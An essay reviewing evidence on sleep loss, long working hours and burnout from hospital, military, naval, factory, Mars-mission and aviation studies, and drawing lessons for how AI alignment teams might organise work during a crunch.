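The most useful comparison for a small group of experts is between the Boston trial and ROSTERS. Both gave doctors shorter shifts and more sleep, but errors fell in Boston, where the hospital added a doctor, and rose in ROSTERS, where each doctor took on more patients. Workload is the best available explanation, and it fits the pattern among the six hospitals in ROSTERS, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the trials also differed in other ways.

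Suppose three alignment researchers each spend 80 hours a week reviewing changes to a model, and together they review 90. They have two hours and 40 minutes for each change. If they cut their week to 60 hours and still review 90 changes, they have two hours for each. They are better rested but have a quarter less time, so they might catch more flaws or fewer. A fourth reviewer would restore the lost time. Without one, the team could keep the original time per change by reviewing only 67 changes a week and making the rest wait.

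These figures are invented, but they show that a manager who shortens hours also has to decide what happens to unfinished work. A rule that sends people home at seven does little good if they skip checks to finish by then or take the remaining reviews home.

Finding a fourth person was relatively easy in Boston, because a hospital has many interns with similar training, and one can take over another's patients after a conversation. It is less certain that an alignment team can share its work this way. A newcomer who needs weeks of explanation would at first take time from the people she was supposed to relieve, so a team that wants her help in a crunch would have to train her beforehand.

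## What happens to soldiers and commanders in sustained operations?

Armies and navies have studied people doing their usual jobs through days of little or no sleep, often in whole teams. In 1977, US Army researchers had four artillery teams fight a simulated battle in a laboratory. Each team of five young men from the 82nd Airborne Division ran a fire direction centre, which receives requests for artillery fire, plots the targets on charts and calculates how to aim the guns.

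### Accurate answers, neglected preparation

*Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat* (Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, 1981) describes two kinds of work. Some requests were for immediate fire, and role players objected over the radio if the team was slow or inaccurate. Other messages listed targets that might come up later. The team was supposed to calculate the aim for these in advance and revise it when the weather changed. If it didn't, nobody objected, at least until a request for fire arrived.

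All four teams generally stayed accurate on the immediate requests until they stopped, though three of them became more than 35% slower at the most routine ones. Two teams fell far behind on preparation. Over the first 36 hours, they never finished 21% and 30% of the work on possible targets, compared with 4% and 12% for the other two. They skipped weather updates most often. One of them skipped every update and the other skipped 86%, while the better teams skipped 12% and 36%. One man in each team was responsible for the updates, nobody asked him for them, and skipping one caused only a small error.

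Sleep loss was only one of the reasons. The two struggling teams were less skilled from the start, and the researchers had told them they might have to work for 86 hours, while the other teams expected about 38. One of the struggling teams hardly did any updates even when fresh. But both teams' preparation got much worse as the hours passed, and they quit after 45 and 48 hours. By then, one had made several errors that would have endangered friendly troops in a real battle.

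Belenky, Penetar and colleagues (1994) later gave a more alarming account of the same study in *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*. They write that after about 24 hours, the teams stopped updating their map of friendly and enemy positions. Early in the exercise, when researchers requested fire on a hospital, the teams checked the map and questioned the request. Later they fired without hesitation, though they still calculated the aim correctly.

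Banderet and colleagues did not mention a hospital in their report. They recorded that one struggling team left about 80% of position reports undecoded by the end, up from 30%, which is consistent with the team neglecting its map. But they also noted that this team's officer kept watching for restricted areas until he stopped the exercise. An earlier review of military research, Belenky, Krueger and colleagues' *Effects of Continuous Operations (CONOPS) on Soldier and Unit Performance* (1987), wrongly states that all four teams quit. The hospital story is therefore weaker evidence than the counts of unfinished work.

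If checking fails before output does, other people may not notice the problem at first. On immediate requests, the gun crews still received generally accurate numbers, only more slowly. The neglect became apparent when someone requested fire on a target from the advance list, because the two struggling teams made more and more errors on those targets. A tired alignment team could likewise keep running its safety tests on schedule while nobody asks whether they still suit a model that has changed since they were written. A manager who counted completed tests would see at most a delay. The artillery teams did best at jobs that others requested and checked, so an alignment team could have a colleague request each important check at a fixed time. This is an inference, because the study did not compare the same job with and without such requests.

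Two other studies in the 1987 review fit this pattern. Twelve army helicopter pilots flew, or used a simulator, for 11 to 14 hours a day for five days on about four hours' sleep a night. They completed every mission, but by the fourth day they sometimes forgot safety or communication checks. Tank crews who worked for 48 hours without sleep got slightly worse at spotting targets but did routine maintenance as well as before. The researchers had assigned the maintenance and were measuring it, so the crews had a reason to keep it up.

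Belenky also interviewed soldiers after a friendly-fire incident in the 1991 Gulf War. After more than 48 hours of broken sleep, American crews in a line of armoured vehicles destroyed two vehicles at the other end of their own line, though the men inside escaped. The crews aimed well but had lost their sense of direction and believed they were firing forward. The fight was sudden and took place in the middle of the night among burning vehicles, so rested crews might have made the same mistake.

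### Cold, exertion and days without sleep

The British Army studied longer periods in two field trials called Early Call. Haslam's *The Military Performance of Soldiers in Continuous Operations* reports that 68 paratroopers defended positions on a cold, wet moor in the first trial, which lasted nine days. One platoon had no scheduled sleep, another had an hour and a half a night, and a third had three hours. Everyone in the platoon with no scheduled sleep had left by the fourth day. All nine days were completed by 48% of the platoon with an hour and a half and 91% of the platoon with three hours.

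The soldiers could still aim, but their attention got worse. Their shots at a fixed mark landed as close together as before when they fired in their own time, but they hit fewer targets when they had to watch for ones that popped up at unpredictable moments. Over the first four days, scores on tasks that required thought or vigilance fell to about half their normal level.

That figure probably overstates the effect of sleep loss. The soldiers took the mental tests in the daytime when rested but in the early hours of the morning during the trial, some of them half an hour after waking. Their body clocks and sleep inertia would have lowered those scores even without sleep loss. Cold and damp also seem to have lowered them. After heavy rain, the soldiers spent a night in a warm camp with no extra sleep, and their scores improved.

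In the second trial, ten infantrymen had no scheduled sleep for 90 hours and then slept four hours a night for six days. By the third day, their logical reasoning scores averaged about 35% of normal and their decoding scores about 50%, while hits on pop-up targets had fallen by only a fifth. With four hours' sleep a night, their reasoning recovered to roughly 80% of normal in tests at 1 p.m. and 1 a.m., but it stayed at about 35% at 5.45 a.m., just after they woke. The early-morning result is a concern for teams that rely on people on call, although these soldiers had no emergency to rouse them. "Normal" meant performance after six-hour nights, so a comparison with fully rested soldiers might have shown a larger decline.

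In *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance*, Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997) tested 68 trainees for the US Navy SEALs, a special operations force, before and during "Hell Week", when trainees exercise around the clock with very little sleep. The table compares their average scores after about 73 hours with their scores beforehand.

| Task | Change after about 73 hours |
|---|---|
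| Spotting signals on a screen | Hits fell from 90% to 53%, and false alarms nearly tripled |
| Matching patterns from memory | 16% fewer correct answers, and 42% slower |
| Learning a sequence of key presses | 23% more errors, and 63% slower |
| Shooting a rifle | Shots more than twice as spread out, and 50% longer to aim |

Most of the trainees had taken caffeine shortly before the later tests, so the averages may understate the harm. Their shooting got much worse, while the British soldiers who went without sleep still grouped their shots at a fixed target as closely as before. The tests differed, but exertion and other hardships probably contributed to the trainees' decline. Trials like these can't separate the effects of sleep loss from those of cold, hunger and exhaustion.

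Angus and Heslegrave (1985), in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*, avoided most of those hardships by running their experiment indoors. Their volunteers stayed awake for 54 hours, continuously handling the kind of messages that reach a brigade headquarters. According to the 1987 review, their performance was almost normal for 18 hours, then fell to 70% of its starting level by 24 hours and 40% by 48 hours. Most of the decline came between 3 and 6 a.m. Short rests and exercise made little difference. This is the closest of these studies to office work, although the volunteers worked almost without a break, which tires people even when they have slept.

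These results could overstate or understate how much sleep loss would impair alignment researchers, because their work and conditions differ from soldiers'. Few researchers would stay awake for three days, and they can usually sleep in a warm, quiet room. But soldiers have practised many of their tasks until the tasks need little thought, and well-practised skills hold up better under sleep loss. A researcher trying to explain a model's unexpected behaviour has no practised routine to follow. We therefore can't use the percentages from these trials to predict how much worse a tired alignment team would do.

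### Foreseeing fewer problems

In *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013) tested the ability to foresee what could go wrong, a skill closer to alignment work. Sixty-two first-year cadets at Norway's naval academy prepared for a combat mission in a ship simulator, once when rested and once after five days with about two and a half hours' sleep a day. They had ten minutes just before the mission to list every tactical or moral problem that might occur, such as being seen on the way to the target area or killing civilians. Half of them did the rested exercise first, and both tests took place in the early afternoon.

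When short of sleep, the cadets listed an average of 3.5 tactical problems instead of 4.7, and 2.0 moral problems instead of 3.0. Experts who did not know which cadets were tired rated how likely and how serious each problem was. The average rating did not clearly fall, so the cadets still named important problems but thought of fewer. The researchers suggest that training had made noticing the obvious problems almost automatic.

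The researchers didn't measure how well the missions went, so the problems that tired cadets left out may not have mattered. The cadets may also have thought of more problems than they bothered to write down. Still, this is some of the most relevant military evidence for an alignment team, which has to list the ways a model might fail before it can test for them. Because a reader can't see from the list what its author failed to think of, the team could ask a rested colleague to write her own list before she reads the first one.

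In an earlier experiment, published in 2010, Olsen had 71 officer cadets judge moral dilemmas when rested and when short of sleep. Sleep Education's *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Troops' Moral Decision-making Ability* (2010) reports that the tired cadets were more likely to go "by the book". In the 2013 paper, Olsen and colleagues add that the tired cadets' judgments had become more self-serving.

The first-year cadets judged dilemmas in a test, which differs from acting on them, and they had little experience of command. A tired officer who follows a good rule may also do less harm than one who improvises. But relying on rules would be more dangerous in a crunch, when a team is likely to meet situations that its rules don't cover.

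Another experiment, led by William Killgore, found that people awake for 53 hours were more willing to call difficult courses of action appropriate and took longer over dilemmas that involved them personally. Killgore cautioned that this did not show that they had become less moral, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Sleep deprivation affects moral judgment*. Sleep loss seems to change moral judgments, but the two experiments don't show a consistent direction.

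### Months of short sleep at sea

Military evidence is thinner for periods longer than a few days. Belenky and colleagues describe a computer model of an artillery company. In it, soldiers who slept four hours a night at first fired a greater number of accurate rounds per day than those who slept seven, because they had more time to work, but by the third day they fired fewer. The model used data from people who had not slept at all, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of short nights.

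Belenky's group also cites studies of US Army Ranger School, a 58-day course in which soldiers averaged 3.2 hours of sleep a night in one class and 3.6 in two others. According to anecdotal accounts, they could march and answer when spoken to but struggled to grasp their situation or act on their own initiative, a state they called "droning".

Two collisions in 2017 drew attention to sleep in the US Navy. The destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in June and August, and 17 sailors died. The Navy found that overwork, fatigue and inadequate training had all contributed, according to *Navy Readiness* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Rested crews might still have had the collisions, since badly trained people can make serious mistakes after a full night's sleep. The causes may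 also have reinforced one another, because an overworked crew has less time to train.

After the collisions, the Navy told commanders to ensure at least seven hours' sleep, and to limit continuous shifts to eight hours and workdays to 12. Several years later, only 40% of surface ships had adopted the seven-hour minimum, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to do a better job managing fatigue among sleep-deprived sailors* (2021). GAO estimated from a 2020 survey that 14% of officers had slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and 67% had slept five or less. The Washington Times (2021) reported that more than 80% of the officers who responded said fatigue hurt operations on board.

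The Navy had also let its ships become more short-handed. In October 2016, they had on average 8% fewer enlisted sailors than the Navy's own workload studies showed they needed, and by September 2020 the gap was 15%. Another GAO audit found that the Navy counted some junior sailors as filling posts that needed senior ones, according to gCaptain's *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*. A ship can therefore look better staffed on paper than it is, and so can an alignment team if few of its members can make the hardest judgments.

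GAO's follow-up audit, *Navy Readiness* (2023), reported that sailors in the surface fleet were averaging 5.25 hours of sleep, although the standard by then gave them at least 7.5 hours a day to sleep. According to Naval Technology's *US Navy must continue to address sailor fatigue, GAO says*, the Navy told Congress that most deployed ships had met its fatigue-management goals, but officials could not produce documents to confirm this.

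By January 2026, the Navy had fully carried out only four of the eight recommendations that GAO made in 2021. Two pilot programmes that used body sensors to track sailors' sleep still had no dedicated funding to expand. The Navy expected to decide by September 2027, ten years after the collisions, how to fund and run a fatigue programme. It was also designing better mattresses, because sailors had named uncomfortable mattresses and workload as main causes of poor sleep.

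These figures can't show whether the 2017 rules improved sleep, because they include no comparable measurement from before. But three years later, most officers were still sleeping far less than the rules required. Like the hospitals that shortened shifts without adding doctors, the Navy had not cut the work or found enough people to do it.

### Why leaders sleep least

Belenky's group measured sleep during 14-day army exercises in the California desert. Soldiers in squads and vehicle crews averaged seven to eight hours a night, while those in battalion and brigade headquarters, who plan and direct the fighting, averaged little more than four. The junior soldiers got better at their jobs during the exercises, while the senior ones were working mechanically by the end. Sleep may not explain all of this, since the junior soldiers probably also had more to learn.

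Leaders have fewer chances to sleep because other people need their decisions at all hours. In the artillery study, the officer and his senior sergeant were among those who worked most continuously. A soldier can hand over a radio in a few minutes, but handing over command takes longer because the commander has to pass on what he knows about the whole operation.

Leaders may also sleep badly when they get the chance. Commanders who had taken Belenky's advice to nap told him they had slept for four hours and felt no better. When he asked where, they typically said in a corner of the operations centre, where people talked and radios crackled day and night. He suspected the noise kept disturbing their sleep without waking them. In an experiment he cites, sounds that only briefly changed sleepers' brain waves removed the benefit of sleep, even though people slept for almost their normal time.

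Worry can keep leaders awake too. One artillery team had 34 hours to rest between its two sleepless runs, but its officer slept only an hour the night before the second run. Banderet and colleagues thought he was anxious about what was coming.

Good leadership doesn't make up for much lost sleep. In the first Early Call trial, an experienced sergeant led the platoon that slept an hour and a half a night, and according to the 1987 review, he persuaded more of his men to stay. But observers judged his platoon ineffective after six days, while the platoon that slept three hours a night lasted all nine days under weaker leadership.

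The head of an alignment team could easily end up like the battalion staff, attending every meeting and answering every alert before deciding whether to release a model. Nobody has measured whether alignment leads sleep less than their colleagues. A team could protect its leader's sleep by naming a deputy with the knowledge and authority to make urgent decisions alone at night, including the decision to shut a system down. Otherwise, colleagues would keep waking the leader, much as noise wakes a commander sleeping in an operations centre.

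## What do months of long hours do, even to people who sleep?

A team could protect its sleep during a crunch and still work very long hours. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night and works 70 hours a week still has 42 hours left for everything else. To measure the effect of long hours alone, researchers would have to lengthen people's working hours while keeping their sleep the same. Most of the long-term evidence comes from people whose sleep nobody controlled, so it only partly separates the effect of long hours from the effect of short sleep.

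### Seventy-hour weeks in the First World War

When the First World War began, the British government suspended limits on working hours in arms factories, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men. In 1915 it set up a committee on munition workers' health, and the committee's investigators collected factory records of hours and output. Pencavel reanalysed these records in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014). His main data are 122 weekly averages from four groups of workers, mostly women, who machined fuse parts at a large factory in the Midlands. The groups' average week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours.

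Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, each further hour added less. If x is the number of hours beyond 49, Pencavel's estimates imply that the extra weekly output is about

126x − 4.5x²

on an index that averaged about 6,300 a week. Working 56 hours instead of 49 therefore adds about 660 units. Working 63 hours adds about 880, the most possible, and working 70 adds only 660 again. Going from 49 hours to 63 lengthened the week by 29% but raised output by only about 14%. Few of the recorded weeks were longer than 63 hours, so the evidence that output actually fell beyond that point is weak. Pencavel's more cautious conclusion is that above 60 hours, extra time made little difference.

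Weeks that included Sunday work produced about 10% less than weeks with the same number of hours and no Sunday work. Once Pencavel allowed for this, output peaked at 68 hours instead of 63, so the missing day off explains some of the flattening. His printed coefficients imply that seven ten-hour days produced roughly 10% more than six eight-hour days, a small gain for 46% more hours, although he writes that the shorter week produced slightly more.

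Output did not flatten for one group Pencavel examined, 43 women who cut heavy shell forgings to length and always had one day off a week. It stayed roughly proportional to their hours, up to 63 a week. Women on the same job, who alternated weekly between day and night shifts, produced about 9% more per hour at night, so work of this kind is probably a poor test of alertness.

The analysis includes no data on sleep, and short nights may have caused some of the harm from the longest weeks. It probably understates fatigue, because workers who fell ill from long hours dropped out of the figures and patriotism may have kept tired people going. But hours varied partly because of holidays, shortages of materials and the army's demand for shells, so the workers' own preferences matter less here than in most surveys. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel argues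 that a long week can also do harm in the following week, because it leaves too little time to recover.

The main lesson for research is that output may not rise in proportion to hours. The figures of 49 and 63 hours do not apply to research, and Pencavel expects the threshold to vary between jobs. A researcher's output is also harder to count. A tired machinist makes fewer fuses, but a tired alignment researcher may write as many reports as usual and get one of them wrong. If her colleagues then spend a week building on the mistake, her extra hours have slowed the team down. But she may also solve a problem late on a Saturday because the details are still fresh in her mind, an advantage a machinist would rarely have.

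### A hard day's work and the easier option

Mental fatigue can change people's choices within a day. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, had 40 people work on letter tasks for more than six hours. Twenty-four did hard versions, such as judging whether each letter matched the one three places earlier. The other 16 did easy versions, such as comparing each letter with the one just before it.

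About once a minute, the volunteers also made four choices, each between €50 with a drawback and a smaller sum with little or no drawback. The drawback could be a delay, half an hour of mental work, half an hour of cycling, or a risk of getting nothing. The researchers had set the smaller sums so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time.

As the day went on, people doing the hard tasks increasingly took the smaller sum to avoid waiting or effort. People doing the easy tasks did not, so boredom or the time of day is unlikely to explain the change. The hard tasks did not change how willing people were to take risks.

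A manager would have struggled to notice the fatigue. Only one group's choices had changed, but both groups still got more than 80% of the letters right, their accuracy fell by similar small amounts, and they reported similar increases in tiredness.

Wiehler and colleagues suggest a chemical cause. Hard mental work may let glutamate, which carries signals between brain cells, build up in a region that people use to override habits, making that region harder to use. By the end of the day, the hard-task group had more glutamate there than the easy-task group, but mainly because the level fell in the easy-task group, which the researchers had not expected. A related measure, of how freely glutamate and a similar chemical moved through the tissue, did rise in the hard-task group. The researchers accept that these correlations do not show that glutamate caused the change in choices.

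If the effect extends to alignment work, a researcher might run the last test of the day correctly and then check the result quickly instead of thoroughly. This is a guess, since the volunteers were choosing between sums of money. The experiment also lasted only one day, so it can't show whether a night's sleep removes all the fatigue or whether some of it builds up over weeks.

Mental fatigue may also make people slower to change course. The review *Occupational health, cognitive disorders and occupational neuropsychology* describes research in which fatigued people took longer to plan their moves in a puzzle. They also kept using an old rule more often than people who were not fatigued in a card-sorting test where the correct rule changes without warning.

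These findings differ from what is called ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited store of energy, such as blood sugar, which even a short effort can run down. Wiehler and colleagues write that the theory lacks good evidence, and that the brain's total energy use is thought to stay about the same whatever a person is thinking about. In 2016, the psychologist Martin Hagger coordinated 23 laboratories that repeated an ego-depletion experiment with more than 2,000 people in total and found almost no effect. That experiment involved only a few minutes of effort, so it does not refute a change that takes six hours to appear. It is still a reason for caution about a result from 40 people, although the same research group had found a similar shift towards immediate rewards in an earlier day-long experiment.

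### Long weeks over several years

In *Long working hours and cognitive function* (2009), Virtanen and colleagues used test scores from 2,214 British civil servants in the decades-long Whitehall II study, who were tested in the late 1990s and again about five years later. People who worked more than 55 hours a week scored lower on vocabulary both times than people who worked 40 hours or less, and their reasoning scores declined more. According to the medical news site HCPLive, only 181 people were in the long-hours group, and the differences were about as large as those associated with smoking.

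Long hours may do some of this harm by cutting sleep. In *Long working hours and sleep disturbances* (2009), Whitehall staff who had no sleep problems at first were more likely to start sleeping too little or having trouble falling asleep if they worked long hours. But when Virtanen and colleagues adjusted for sleep disturbances, the link between long hours and test scores remained. This is some evidence that long hours affect scores even when sleep doesn't suffer, though asking people about their sleep is a crude way to measure it, so the adjustment may have been incomplete.

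The civil servants who worked long weeks may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, since nobody assigned them their hours. MercatorNet reports that those who worked more than 55 hours a week were more likely to be married men with more education, higher rank and higher pay. They also drank more and were more distressed. Virtanen and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but could only do so for those they had measured.

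Lower ability could also cause the long hours, since someone who works more slowly than others of the same rank may need longer to finish the same job. The vocabulary result fits this explanation, because the gap already existed at the start and fatigue is unlikely to change a person's knowledge of words much. The later decline in reasoning fits it less well, unless people whose abilities were already getting worse had begun to work longer to compensate. *Overtime may kill brain cells* (Norton, 2009) reports that Virtanen told Reuters Health the reasons for the link were unknown.

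Injuries are a more concrete sign of harm than test scores. Pencavel cites a study that covered more than 10,000 American workers over 13 years. After adjustment for other factors, people who worked at least 60 hours a week had a 23% higher injury rate than others, and for people who worked at least 12 hours a day, the rate was 37% higher. Some of those injuries may have happened because people spent more time near dangerous machinery, and few probably involved errors similar to a bad decision about an AI model.

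### Does burnout impair thinking?

*Cognitive function in clinical burnout* (Gavelin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 17 studies comparing 730 people whose burnout was severe enough to need treatment with 649 healthy people. Overall, the patients scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on tests of thinking. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average patient did better than about 37% of healthy people, instead of 50%. The gap was clearest in attention, memory and executive function, and it seemed to grow on tasks that required keeping more information in mind. The groups did not differ clearly in vocabulary and other long-established knowledge.

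These differences are modest, and the patients were ill enough to seek help. A team that is worn out but still working might show smaller differences or none. Poor sleep is common in burnout, but the studies rarely reported how the patients slept, so they can't show how much of the difference would remain in burnt-out people who slept well.

Reverse causation is a problem here too, because all the comparisons were made at a single point in time. *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout* suggests that people with weaker executive function may struggle to concentrate and manage their time, which wears them out. Burnout could then weaken their executive function further. If so, some members of a team would be at much greater risk than others, even if everyone worked the same hours.

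Patients' sense of their own impairment is a poor guide to how they perform. *Objective cognitive functioning in patients with stress-related disorders* reports that earlier studies found only a weak link, or none, between patients' complaints about their thinking and their test results. However, *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout* cites a 2006 analysis of 16 studies in which more exhausted workers did worse on measures such as customer satisfaction. Still, finding in a survey that a team is exhausted doesn't show that the team is making worse decisions.

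### Engineers on Martian time

The teams that run NASA's Mars missions are more like an alignment team than munition workers are. They are scientists and engineers who make technical decisions against daily deadlines, sometimes for months. A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so a team on Martian time starts work about 40 minutes later each day and drifts from day shifts to night shifts and back.

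NASA expected the 1997 Pathfinder mission to last a week, but it lasted 85 days. Worth's *Step into the Twilight Zone* reports that nobody had planned for this, and that one scientist remembered thinking on day 30 that she couldn't keep going. The staff eventually forced managers to change the schedule. Charles Czeisler, a sleep scientist, called it a mutiny and said the team had been so exhausted that they wanted to switch the rover off. An AI crunch could also outlast the plans made for it, since nobody knows in advance when it will end.

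In 2004 NASA landed two rovers on opposite sides of Mars. *The Effects of the Mars Exploration Rovers (MER) Work Schedule Regime* (DeRoshia, Colletti and Mallis, 2008) studied volunteers from the teams for about four months and analysed sleep and fatigue in 22 of them. On Martian time, their average shift lengthened from 8.8 hours to 10.4, and about a quarter of shifts lasted more than 12 hours. They reported sleeping 6.9 hours a day instead of 8.2, and wrist monitors also showed them spending less time in bed. Eighteen of the 22 said they were more tired, and 12 said they concentrated less well. Two said they had adapted after the first two to four weeks.

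Long hours were only one possible cause, because the volunteers were also sleeping less, perhaps little enough to build up sleep debt, and working against their body clocks. The review *Impact of Shift Work and Long Working Hours on Worker Cognitive Functions* describes studies of other workers in which a disrupted body clock seemed to explain poorer thinking better than fatigue did. An alignment team that worked long hours on the same schedule every day would avoid much of that disruption.

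While the Mars staff grew more tired, automation, training and experience cut the time the team took to plan the rovers' work from 19 hours at first to an average of eight after about three months. These gains can hide fatigue, as practice did in Van Dongen's arithmetic tests. An alignment team whose AI tools improve every month could likewise produce more and more throughout a crunch while its members' judgment got worse.

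Laura Barger and colleagues tried to help staff adapt to the Martian day during the Phoenix mission in 2008. Worth reports that they gave 19 volunteers advice on sleep and caffeine, along with blue lights for their desks, and that 87% adjusted. There was no comparison group, so some might have adjusted without help. Barger and colleagues' 2012 paper reports that performance on tests fell after 21 hours or more awake. It also reports that people slept about six hours a day when their body clocks matched the schedule and about five when they did not. Even people who had adapted were therefore short of sleep, so the experiment can't show what the schedule would do to people who slept enough.

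For the Curiosity rover, NASA limited Martian time to three months and scheduled people for no more than four days in a row. Worth reports that managers wanted to extend Martian time because the mission was behind schedule, but they let the staff vote, and the staff refused.

### Pandemic staff, fire crews and a simulated voyage

Health workers faced a much longer emergency during the COVID-19 pandemic. Koutsimani and Montgomery (2022), in *Burnout and Cognitive Functioning*, write that the pandemic's demands increased health workers' risk of burnout. This finding does not show how well they slept or whether they made worse decisions. Hospital staff also feared infection and saw many patients die, which could exhaust someone even on normal hours.

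In the United States, agencies that fight wildfires normally limit each person's assignment to a fire to 14 days, not counting travel, although managers can extend it. A large fire can burn longer, so new people have to take over from those who know it. The limit reflects a belief that fatigue accumulates, but it does not show whether people's judgment is worse by day 15. It also requires trained replacements, which a small alignment team may not have.

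*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* reports on six people who lived in isolation for 520 days on a simulated mission to Mars. They averaged 7.4 hours of sleep a day. Only one did badly on the attention test, a short version of the PVT. He slept the least, developed worsening insomnia and reported the most stress. The other five kept up their performance, which suggests that a long, monotonous mission need not impair attention in people who sleep enough. However, the experiment tested isolation, not overwork, and six people are too few to show how most people would respond.

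There is very little evidence about how months of long hours affect judgment. The Mars simulation tested reaction times, and the Whitehall study tested reasoning only twice, about five years apart. The surveys of rover teams and of sailors on long deployments mostly recorded how people slept and felt. None of this shows whether someone in the fifth month of 70-hour weeks becomes slower to admit that a plan has failed. An alignment team could collect some evidence by adding a few deliberately flawed changes to its review queue each month and counting how many the reviewers catch. With only a few flaws a month, much of the variation would be due to chance, but a steady fall in the share caught would be a warning sign that the team might otherwise miss while its output was rising.

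## What can duty limits, naps and stimulants achieve?

Most countries limit by law how long airline pilots can work and require a minimum amount of rest. These rules mean that a tired pilot, who may not realise how impaired she is, doesn't have to decide when to stop. Investigators examine airline crashes more closely than mistakes in almost any other job, but they still struggle to establish what part fatigue played.

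### Two crashes

On 18 August 1993, a DC-8 cargo plane crashed about a quarter of a mile from the runway at the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. The captain lost control in a steep turn just before landing, and all three crew members suffered serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the effects of fatigue on the crew's judgment, decisions and flying among the probable causes.

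The crew had been on duty for about 18 hours. According to Albright (2014), whose website for pilots summarises accident reports, the captain had been awake for 23.5 of the previous 28.5 hours. Yet the schedule was legal. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*, a letter to the aviation regulator, explains that such a crew could work at most 16 hours in 24 on domestic flights, but up to 24 on international ones. The company also planned for the crew to fly the empty plane back to Atlanta that night, and flights without cargo had no limit.

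Fatigue was not the only cause. The company had trained the crew poorly for a difficult airport, and nobody had told them that a strobe light there was out of order.

The evidence was less clear after Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing 50 people. Neither pilot noticed that the plane was flying dangerously slowly, and the captain reacted wrongly to the warning that followed. Both had slept badly. The captain had spent the night in the airline's crew room, where he logged into a company computer at 3.10 a.m. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle, sleeping on two cargo planes and then in the crew room.

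But the pilots had talked easily throughout the flight and had caught other problems. The captain had a history of failing flight tests, and a month later another Colgan crew made the same mistake in monitoring their instruments. The NTSB judged that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but its presentation on the investigation, *Fatigue and Commuting*, states that the role of fatigue in their performance could not be determined. Board members disagreed about whether to list fatigue as a contributing factor, according to the travel blog Gadling, and those opposed prevailed.

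Investigators can test a dead pilot's blood for alcohol, but no test shows how tired she was. They have to reconstruct her sleep from phone records and witnesses, then ask whether her mistakes look like those of a tired person. Rested pilots make the same mistakes, so investigators can rarely be certain that fatigue was to blame unless the crew had been awake for an extremely long time, as at Guantanamo Bay.

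Comparing many accidents can reveal effects of fatigue that a single accident can't. The NTSB letter cites a study of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990, which found that the number and types of errors differed with how long each pilot had been awake. An alignment team that made one disastrous release decision would probably never learn whether fatigue had contributed. If team members recorded their sleep and working hours alongside routine reviews, they might at least see whether they missed more flaws when tired.

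### How US limits work

The Colgan pilots' schedules were within the legal limits. The captain had more than 21 hours off before he reported for work on the day of the crash, but nowhere good to sleep. A duty limit can give people time to sleep but doesn't ensure that they use it or sleep well.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules known as Part 117 took effect in January 2014. They cap the duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for work until she parks the plane after her last flight. The cap depends on when she starts. The table gives some of the limits for crews without relief pilots, from *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

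| Start of duty | Maximum hours, one or two flights | Maximum hours, seven or more flights |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3.59 a.m. | 9 | 9 |
| 5 to 5.59 a.m. | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7 to 11.59 a.m. | 14 | 11.5 |
| 5 to 9.59 p.m. | 12 | 9 |
| 11 to 11.59 p.m. | 10 | 9 |

Pilots who start at night have shorter duty limits because the body clock lowers their alertness. The limits also get shorter as the number of flights rises, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding and dangerous parts of the job. An alignment team could likewise set shorter limits for night work and for days with several critical decisions.

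A pilot must have ten hours off before each duty period, including a chance to sleep for eight hours without interruption, and 30 consecutive hours off every week. If she realises that a rest period won't allow eight hours' sleep, she must tell the airline and can't report for work until she has had one that does, according to ALPA's *14 CFR 117.25*, a pilots' union copy of the rule.

Each pilot must also declare herself fit before a flight. If she reports that she is too tired, the airline must not let her continue, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. This protects a pilot who reports her fatigue, but not one who wrongly believes she is fine, as people on short sleep may.

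In 2017 a pilot asked the FAA whether someone who had been awake for 18 hours could declare himself fit for duty. The FAA's *Clarification of fitness for duty standards under 14 C.F.R. § 117.5* replied that the rule does not automatically bar a pilot even after 24 hours awake, because no objective scientific standard exists for measuring fatigue. Pilots have to judge their own reaction to fatigue, with the help of training. The FAA had proposed that airlines also check their pilots for fatigue, but dropped the idea. An alignment team could add a fixed cut-off, such as letting nobody approve a release after 16 hours awake, however fit they feel.

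No experiment has shown that these limits prevent crashes, and fatal airline crashes are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to reveal much. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), which announced the rules, forecast costs of $390 million over ten years. Its main estimate of the benefits was $376 million, and its high estimate was $716 million.

The FAA exempted cargo airlines from Part 117, so a cargo flight like the one to Guantanamo Bay would still not be covered. The agency estimated that including cargo airlines would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth at most about $33 million, because so few people are on board. On this reasoning, strict limits are most worthwhile where a few tired people could harm many others. An alignment team may be in that position, though nobody has estimated the costs and benefits for one.

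### Predicting alertness from a schedule

A fixed limit is the same for a pilot who slept well before a ten-hour shift and one who did not. Airlines can therefore ask the FAA for permission to exceed the limits under a fatigue risk management system, which must be at least as safe as the ordinary rules. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Fatigue risk management system* requires a written policy, training, ways to report fatigue and incidents, monitoring of crews, and an evaluation of how the system performs.

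Many airlines also use scheduling models, computer programs that predict how alert people will be on a planned schedule. A typical program estimates when each person will sleep, then calculates their sleep pressure and circadian rhythm hour by hour. A planner can change any shift in which predicted alertness falls too low.

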